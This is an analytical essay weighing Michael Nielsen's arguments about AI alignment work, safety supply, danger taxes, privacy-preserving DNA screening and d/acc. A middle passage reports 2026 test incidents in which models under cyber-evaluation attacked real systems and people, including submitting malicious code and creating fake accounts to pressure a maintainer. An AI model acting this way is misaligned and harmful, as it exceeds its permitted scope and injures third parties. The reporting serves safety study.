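In 2023 Nielsen described an "alignment dilemma". Practical alignment work might be humanity's only chance of building safe systems, or it might hasten an almost certainly bad outcome while making systems little or no safer. He was "genuinely torn", partly because researchers make the most progress when they can test their ideas on real systems. He also regretted that the dilemma divides people who ought to be allies.

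By June 2025 Nielsen had largely made up his mind. He wrote that he believed many of the people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely. He called this a very strong statement and said he had "never so desperately hoped" to be wrong. He argued that people have mistaken alignment, a subsidiary goal, for the main one, like a swimmer who trains only for stronger arms and ends up slower. He advised working on governance, new institutions or a slowdown instead.

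In 2026 he called powerful and stably aligned AI systems an "oxymoron", which is a stronger word than his arguments support. They show that a world in which every powerful system stays aligned would be unstable, but any one system might stay aligned for as long as its owners took care of it. He still wanted technical alignment as part of a larger effort, because "you still don't want AI systems going rogue". In the same talk he admitted doubts about having stayed out of the field, and wondered whether working towards ASI might be the only way to help bring about a good future.

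### Christiano's defence

In January 2023 Christiano defended his work on RLHF against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. He wrote that RLHF mattered little to anyone's revenue at that time, that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other developers would have adopted RLHF once it was worth the trouble. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress in those years by a few tenths of a percent and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

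He also thought it unwise to delay AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want, which he likened to opposing improvements to the tax code so that voters will hate taxes more. He expected that people would then underestimate what AI systems could do, and that progress would come more abruptly once they realised their mistake. He argued that researchers can't productively study harder alignment failures until they have fixed the simple ones. He thought most useful safety work would happen when systems were close to being dangerous, so a week gained before then was worth less than it seemed.

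A critic commented on the post that ChatGPT had set Google and Microsoft racing, and that its success was mostly due to RLHF. Christiano gave more weight to OpenAI's decisions to train ChatGPT to converse directly with ordinary users and make it easy for them to try, and to the fact that few people had noticed how good the earlier models already were. After some argument about how much investment ChatGPT had attracted, he guessed that its release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen.

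Both figures date from early 2023, before the size of the boom was clear, and they may be far too low. Still, a serious critic of RLHF was talking about months, much less than Nielsen's remark about page 19 suggests. Nielsen admired the essay's honesty but thought Christiano had only partly faced up to the effect of his work.

To decide between them, we would need to know what would have happened without the alignment work. OpenAI might have trained a chatbot on sample conversations and launched it at about the same time, or repeated embarrassments might have kept chatbots off the market for years. That delay would have helped only if people had used it to make the world safer, and Christiano says few were doing so in 2018. Neither Christiano, Nielsen, nor their critics measured any of this.

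Nielsen's own view of markets also weakens his accusation. He argues that there are always plenty of people willing to do work that investors will fund, so one more person doing alignment work that the market already supplies adds little safety. But by the same reasoning, that person does little to speed up AI development, because somebody else would have taken the job. This is a good reason to work on something else, but it doesn't show that the typical alignment researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic has made extinction more likely. The accusation is more plausible against a pioneer, who was harder to replace, or against the profession as a whole.

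Alignment researchers would also leave a gap if they withdrew. One LessWrong reader argued that America and China were both hosting an AI race with nothing to slow it, and that alignment research was the only organised effort to make its outcome good for people. Alignment research is not the only such effort, since Nielsen's talk lists several outside the AI companies. But if the race continues either way, it seems worse to have fewer people checking how the systems behave.

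### Which alignment work the market leaves out

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's at Astera, argues that if a single AI system comes to dominate the world (a "singleton"), our future depends on what that system is trying to do, so alignment is the goal after all. Nielsen answers that he never denied alignment was a goal, but he considers it a subsidiary one and thinks the market is likely to keep supplying plenty of alignment work. He adds that this work has probably both reduced the chance of a singleton and hastened its arrival if one does emerge.

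This answer works only if the market pays for the right kind of alignment. Customers notice when a chatbot insults them, but they can't tell whether a system would stay honest once it was powerful enough not to need their approval. Such a failure could stay hidden for years and then harm everybody, which is the kind of problem Nielsen says markets handle badly. He should therefore count some alignment research as non-market safety. His 2026 wording allows for this, since he says that "nearly all" of the work at the leading AI companies serves their business goals.

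An incident in July 2026 shows how much of this work remains. AISI was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by having it retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the anti-hacking safeguards in Anthropic's general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

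The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, so attacking them might have been an honest mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation by replaying the scenario in simulation, and found that the model's reasons for thinking the people weren't real were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was particularly marked in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

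This was not the first such case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four others, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic identified two recurring faults: the models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious, so the behaviour seems to be rare, at least in the company's records.

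No malicious user was involved in any of these incidents. The testers wanted the models to attack a simulated target, but the models attacked strangers. Somebody has to work on that problem whether or not recipes for ruin exist. In the Mythos 5 case, some of the people working on it were at a government institute with no product to sell, which fits Nielsen's advice to work on non-market safety better than his advice to avoid alignment. AISI has also tightened the security and monitoring of its test environments on the principle that they must prevent harm however a model behaves, an approach Nielsen recommends for the wider world.

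## Wise optimism and the supply of safety

If guardrails on AI systems aren't enough to protect us, people also have to make the world around those systems safer, and do it fast enough. In the 2024 essay, Nielsen tries to work out how, and asks whether someone who expects an ASI to find recipes for ruin can reasonably be an optimist.

### Two pictures of progress

Nielsen starts with two rough pictures of where technology is taking us. In the first, deeper understanding keeps increasing the good and the harm that an ordinary person can do, until one person can cause a catastrophe. Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, a national tragedy that didn't threaten humanity. Nielsen asks how many people someone like Breivik could kill with future technology.

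The second picture, which Nielsen half-jokingly calls "Kumbaya", comes from history. Over the past four centuries individuals have gained enormous power, yet violence has fallen and life has become much safer. He credits cooperation, shared norms and better institutions. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) admitted that he didn't know how to reconcile the two pictures. By December of that year, his answer was that people had produced the extra safety by their own ingenuity. Societies can therefore produce too little of it, and he began to write about the "supply of safety".

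The history is less reassuring than it looks, because we can infer little about rare disasters from a falling murder rate. Since 1945, most people's chance of dying violently has been low by historical standards, but nuclear weapons have greatly increased the number of people who could be killed in a single afternoon.

Nielsen distinguishes wise optimism from foolish optimism. A foolish optimist denies the danger, like a cancer patient who decides to "choose optimism" and carries on as if nothing were wrong. A wise optimist accepts that the danger is real and works to keep safety ahead of it. Nielsen acknowledges that the comparison with the patient is fair only if the danger is real. Someone who has studied the argument and thinks recipes for ruin are very unlikely isn't in denial.

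Nielsen also sees "hubris in pessimism", because people easily confuse "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution". He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who came back from the Manhattan Project, saw people building a bridge, and thought they were crazy to bother. Almost forty years later, Feynman was glad they had gone ahead. The story is a good answer to despair, though we can only hear stories like it because the world survived.

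### Between accelerating and stopping

In the public debate about ASI, one camp wants to build it as fast as possible and mostly dismisses the danger. Another takes the danger seriously and sees little hope except in stopping. Nielsen leaned towards stopping when he began studying the subject. By the end of 2024 he was more sympathetic to "coceleration", his word for developing safety and capability together, provided safety stays sufficient.

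That condition requires capability work to wait whenever safety falls behind, and Nielsen thinks we already have too little of the safety that markets don't provide. Applying coceleration strictly today would therefore look a lot like a slowdown. It differs from stopping mainly because it has a condition for starting again, but nobody has said how to measure whether safety is sufficient.

Coceleration is Nielsen's version of an older idea, differential technological development. Bostrom introduced that term in 2002 to mean slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect us from other technologies. The order of invention can matter a lot. For example, a vaccine that exists before an engineered virus is much more useful than one that arrives a year after it.

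Nielsen uses several examples to show that it is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. A country with a shield against nuclear missiles can attack others with less fear of retaliation. Geoengineering might limit global warming, but it might also disrupt the Indian monsoon. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up, partly because it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen wants independent groups to keep re-evaluating what counts as protective. That seems right, and funders should be wary of anyone who calls a new technology "obviously" defensive. But many cases are clear enough to act on, such as flame-retardant building materials.

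In the 2024 essay, Nielsen used this as the basis for a wider alignment problem, which is how a civilisation can keep protective technology ahead of dangerous technology while preserving liberal values. Without the last condition, a police state or a ban on science might count as a solution. In 2026 he restated the problem as how to supply enough safety for a civilisation to flourish and defend itself. He thinks every civilisation has to solve it repeatedly, since each new technology brings new dangers. Even a society of machines that had wiped us out would need some way to stop its members from destroying one another.

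### The refrigerator and the ozone layer

Nielsen's best example of people solving a problem like this begins with refrigerators. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The market had worked well, because customers wanted safe refrigerators. But CFCs also damaged the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Scientists took decades to understand this, and no customer had a selfish reason to care, since one refrigerator has no noticeable effect on the ozone layer.

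Governments had to act together, through the Vienna Convention and then the Montreal Protocol, which required a worldwide switch away from CFCs. These were the first treaties that every member of the United Nations ratified. Commercial interest helped, because DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and stood to profit from them. DuPont hesitated but then supported the switch, and other manufacturers followed. Nielsen compares this to Saudi Aramco and ExxonMobil being about to become the world's largest renewable energy companies. He wonders whether the treaties would have done so well if DuPont had fought them.

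The substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down too. This supports Nielsen's claim that no society solves the problem once and for all.

ASI would be a much harder case than CFCs. Scientists could measure CFCs in the air and see the hole they made in the ozone layer, and only a small number of companies produced them. The dangers Nielsen expects from ASI would be hidden, slow to appear and shared by everyone, with no single culprit. For example, one laboratory might publish a method, another might use it to build a model for designing drugs, a third party might remove the guardrails, and a stranger might then design a poison, and each of them could blame somebody else.

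The most important difference may be that CFCs had a substitute. DuPont could sell another chemical that cooled food just as well without destroying ozone. If Nielsen is right that deep understanding is always dual use, no company can sell the benefits of ASI without the dangerous power, so there may be no company with a commercial reason to support a treaty, as DuPont had.

### Charging developers for danger

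A Pigouvian tax, a standard remedy in economics, charges sellers for the harm their product does to other people. This gives them a reason to sell less of it or make it safer. Nielsen suggests a danger tax of this kind on AI developers, who would pay for the harm their systems can be expected to cause.

The price is hard to set even for carbon dioxide, which officials can count in tonnes. American administrations have disagreed about how much damage a tonne does. Nielsen gives rough figures of $50 under Obama, less than $10 under Trump and over $200 under Biden. He finds the fourfold gap between the two Democrats the most striking, since party politics can't easily explain it.

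AI risk has no unit to tax, like a tonne of carbon, and the worst harm might come from something nobody has discovered yet. Nielsen says the physics of 1901 to 1932 looked entirely beneficial, so a tax official of the time would have had no reason to tax it for the risk of nuclear weapons. For an ASI that could wipe out humanity, he says the tax should be essentially unlimited.

A finite tax would hardly be more practical. Suppose we value each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, an invented figure. The developer of a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody would owe $8 billion, while a one-in-a-thousand chance would raise the tax to $8 trillion. Informed people disagree about the risk by at least a factor of a thousand, so the tax would mainly reflect the opinions of whoever set it.

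The tax would also charge people who use AI harmlessly for damage done by others. Nielsen replies that they aren't entirely innocent, because their money pays for more dangerous systems later. He recommends starting with narrow taxes, for example on security vulnerabilities, and learning from them. This is sensible, because officials can count vulnerabilities and roughly price them, but they won't learn from this how to price unknown harms.

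### Surveillance that limits the watchers

A more direct approach is to look for people preparing a catastrophe and stop them. We already rely on monitoring for protection against fire, aircraft accidents and the spread of nuclear weapons. But whoever monitors others gains power over them. Nielsen therefore proposes "provably beneficial surveillance", which would be good enough to prevent catastrophes while protecting liberal values. Technology and rival institutions would limit the watchers' power, so nobody would have to trust their good character.

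His most developed example is DNA synthesis. A laboratory can send a genetic sequence to a company online and receive the DNA by post. Companies that do roughly 80% of this work belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members voluntarily screen customers and check orders against a database of dangerous pathogens. Members keep records of every order for at least eight years and don't have to encrypt them, so a thief or spy could learn a lot about their customers' research.

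Researchers have proposed ways to screen orders while revealing less, and a collaboration called SecureDNA has built a prototype that includes some of them:

- **Encrypted screening.** Software scrambles the order before sending it to the screening service and compares it with a list of hazards scrambled in the same way. The service learns whether there is a match without learning what the customer ordered. The company that makes the DNA still has to read the sequence.
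- **Private lists.** Trusted experts can add a newly discovered hazard without anyone else learning what it is. This matters because a public list of the worst pathogens is also a shopping list.
- **Sealed records.** The company keeps an encrypted copy of each order. If an unknown pathogen appears later, investigators can check it against the sealed records. If they find a match, an outside authority supplies a key, much as a judge issues a search warrant, to open that record and identify the buyer.

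The sealed records would help with newly designed organisms that aren't on any list, but only after somebody had released one. They might deter a person who fears prison, but would do little to deter a doomsday cult. If the organism's design were a recipe for ruin, identifying the buyer afterwards would be too late to prevent the disaster. Screening beforehand works only for dangers that somebody already recognises. Nielsen imagines a nineteenth-century general who visits the Manhattan Project and can tell from its scale and secrecy that something important is happening, but has no idea what.

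Defensive work can also create attackers. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher who had helped with the investigation.

Many people tell Nielsen that surveillance on a large enough scale always leads to tyranny. He replies that the objection "tautologically" can't apply to provably beneficial surveillance, since a tyrannical system wouldn't qualify. His reply is true but unhelpful, because the objectors doubt that any system could qualify. Bostrom had discussed constant worldwide surveillance as a response to a vulnerable world. Brewer (2022) had already weighed its costs and benefits in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* and concluded that it wasn't a good idea as things stood.

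Nielsen is much closer to the objectors than his reply suggests. He calls surveillance "an idea of last resort" and says this was the most unpleasant part of the essay to write. He thinks that, with existing ideas about governance, surveillance might be as bad as the danger it is meant to prevent. When he was asked in 2026, in effect, whether anyone could build such a system, he answered, "Not with current understanding." His better argument for working on it is that governments already expand surveillance after every crisis, usually with designs that suit the police, so somebody should have a less dangerous design ready.

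DNA screening is also an unusually easy case, because most buyers use a few companies, which can check orders without watching anyone's home. A recipe for ruin that used ordinary materials would have no such checkpoint, and looking for people following it would mean watching nearly everyone.

### Buterin's defensive programme

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also distrusts central power, and has a more optimistic programme called d/acc. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. Buterin wants people to build technologies that make defence easier than attack, preferably without giving a small group extreme power. One of his favourite examples is Switzerland, which is easy to trade with and hard to invade. He set out the programme in November 2023 in an essay, "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023)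 described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) called d/acc "a terrific vision" but doubted that it was enough. Buterin doesn't explain how to make safety more profitable. Nielsen notes that the companies that made Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. D/acc also offers no solution to dominant recipes for ruin, against which defence hardly helps.

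Both objections also apply to coceleration. A year later, Nielsen suggested a tax to make safety financially worthwhile, though he concedes it would be extremely difficult to set. For the worst recipes, he suggested a form of surveillance that nobody yet knows how to build.

Computer security should be one of the best fields for d/acc, because a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it, and copying the repair takes almost no effort. But after a defender finds a flaw, somebody has to check the report, write a repair and get users to install it, and meanwhile an attacker can look for the same flaw.

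Nielsen warned in 2026 that defence often lags behind discovery because it depends on institutions, which move more slowly than technology. Defenders will probably find it even harder to keep up in biology, where they have to manufacture a vaccine and persuade people to take it.

### Which world, and which employer

Nielsen ends the 2024 essay with a choice between two futures. In the "posthuman world", people live alongside many new kinds of minds and gradually hand much of their power to them, while safety grows quickly enough to match. In the "precautionary world", people radically slow down ASI, synthetic biology and other destabilising technologies, and try to keep as much freedom and prosperity as they can. He first favoured precaution but came to see serious dangers in both. He doesn't trust the organisations building the posthuman world to put non-market safety first, but would choose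 that world if he did.

The comparison is lopsided because Nielsen hardly describes the precautionary world. He calls this "a significant shortcoming" and says he might write a separate set of notes on that world. His *xrisk* page, which lists his work on existential risk up to February 2026, doesn't include any such notes.

This gap matters by his own reasoning. He argues in the same essay that people organise themselves around detailed visions of things that don't exist yet, which he calls "hyper-entities", and that ASI attracts so much money and talent because it is such a vision. A slowdown that nobody has described in comparable detail will have trouble competing with ASI.

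Nielsen advises people to work on non-market safety and differential technological development, which for some will mean climate, biosafety or nuclear safety. He advises against joining an AI company unless it is making major sacrifices for non-market safety, and in 2024 he wasn't sure that any leading company was. By his account, OpenAI promised to be open, non-profit and answerable to a board that put humanity first, and Anthropic promised to concentrate on research over commercial products, but neither kept its promises. In 2025 he suggested a simpler way to judge any job, by asking whether the work makes AI companies more powerful or builds up governance and defences elsewhere.

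Some reactions to the 2024 essay are warm but don't test its proposals. A short blog post, *Michael Nielsen* (2024), quoted the essay's conclusions and urged people to read the whole thing. In a podcast interview, *Michael Nielsen on being a wise optimist about science and technology* (2025), Nielsen discussed optimism, military AI and the design of AI tools.

One LessWrong reader of Nielsen's 2025 talk had "a little trouble figuring out what he actually advocates". The talk mentioned differential technological development, d/acc and coceleration without defining them, so the reader had to follow the links to learn their meanings. The complaint is fair, and the definitions only partly answer it, because all three terms describe a direction rather than a plan. Nielsen more or less agrees. In the talk's postscript, he answers the question of what to do instead of alignment with "I wish I knew".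 His 2024 essay is more specific, but he has the least confidence in its boldest proposals.
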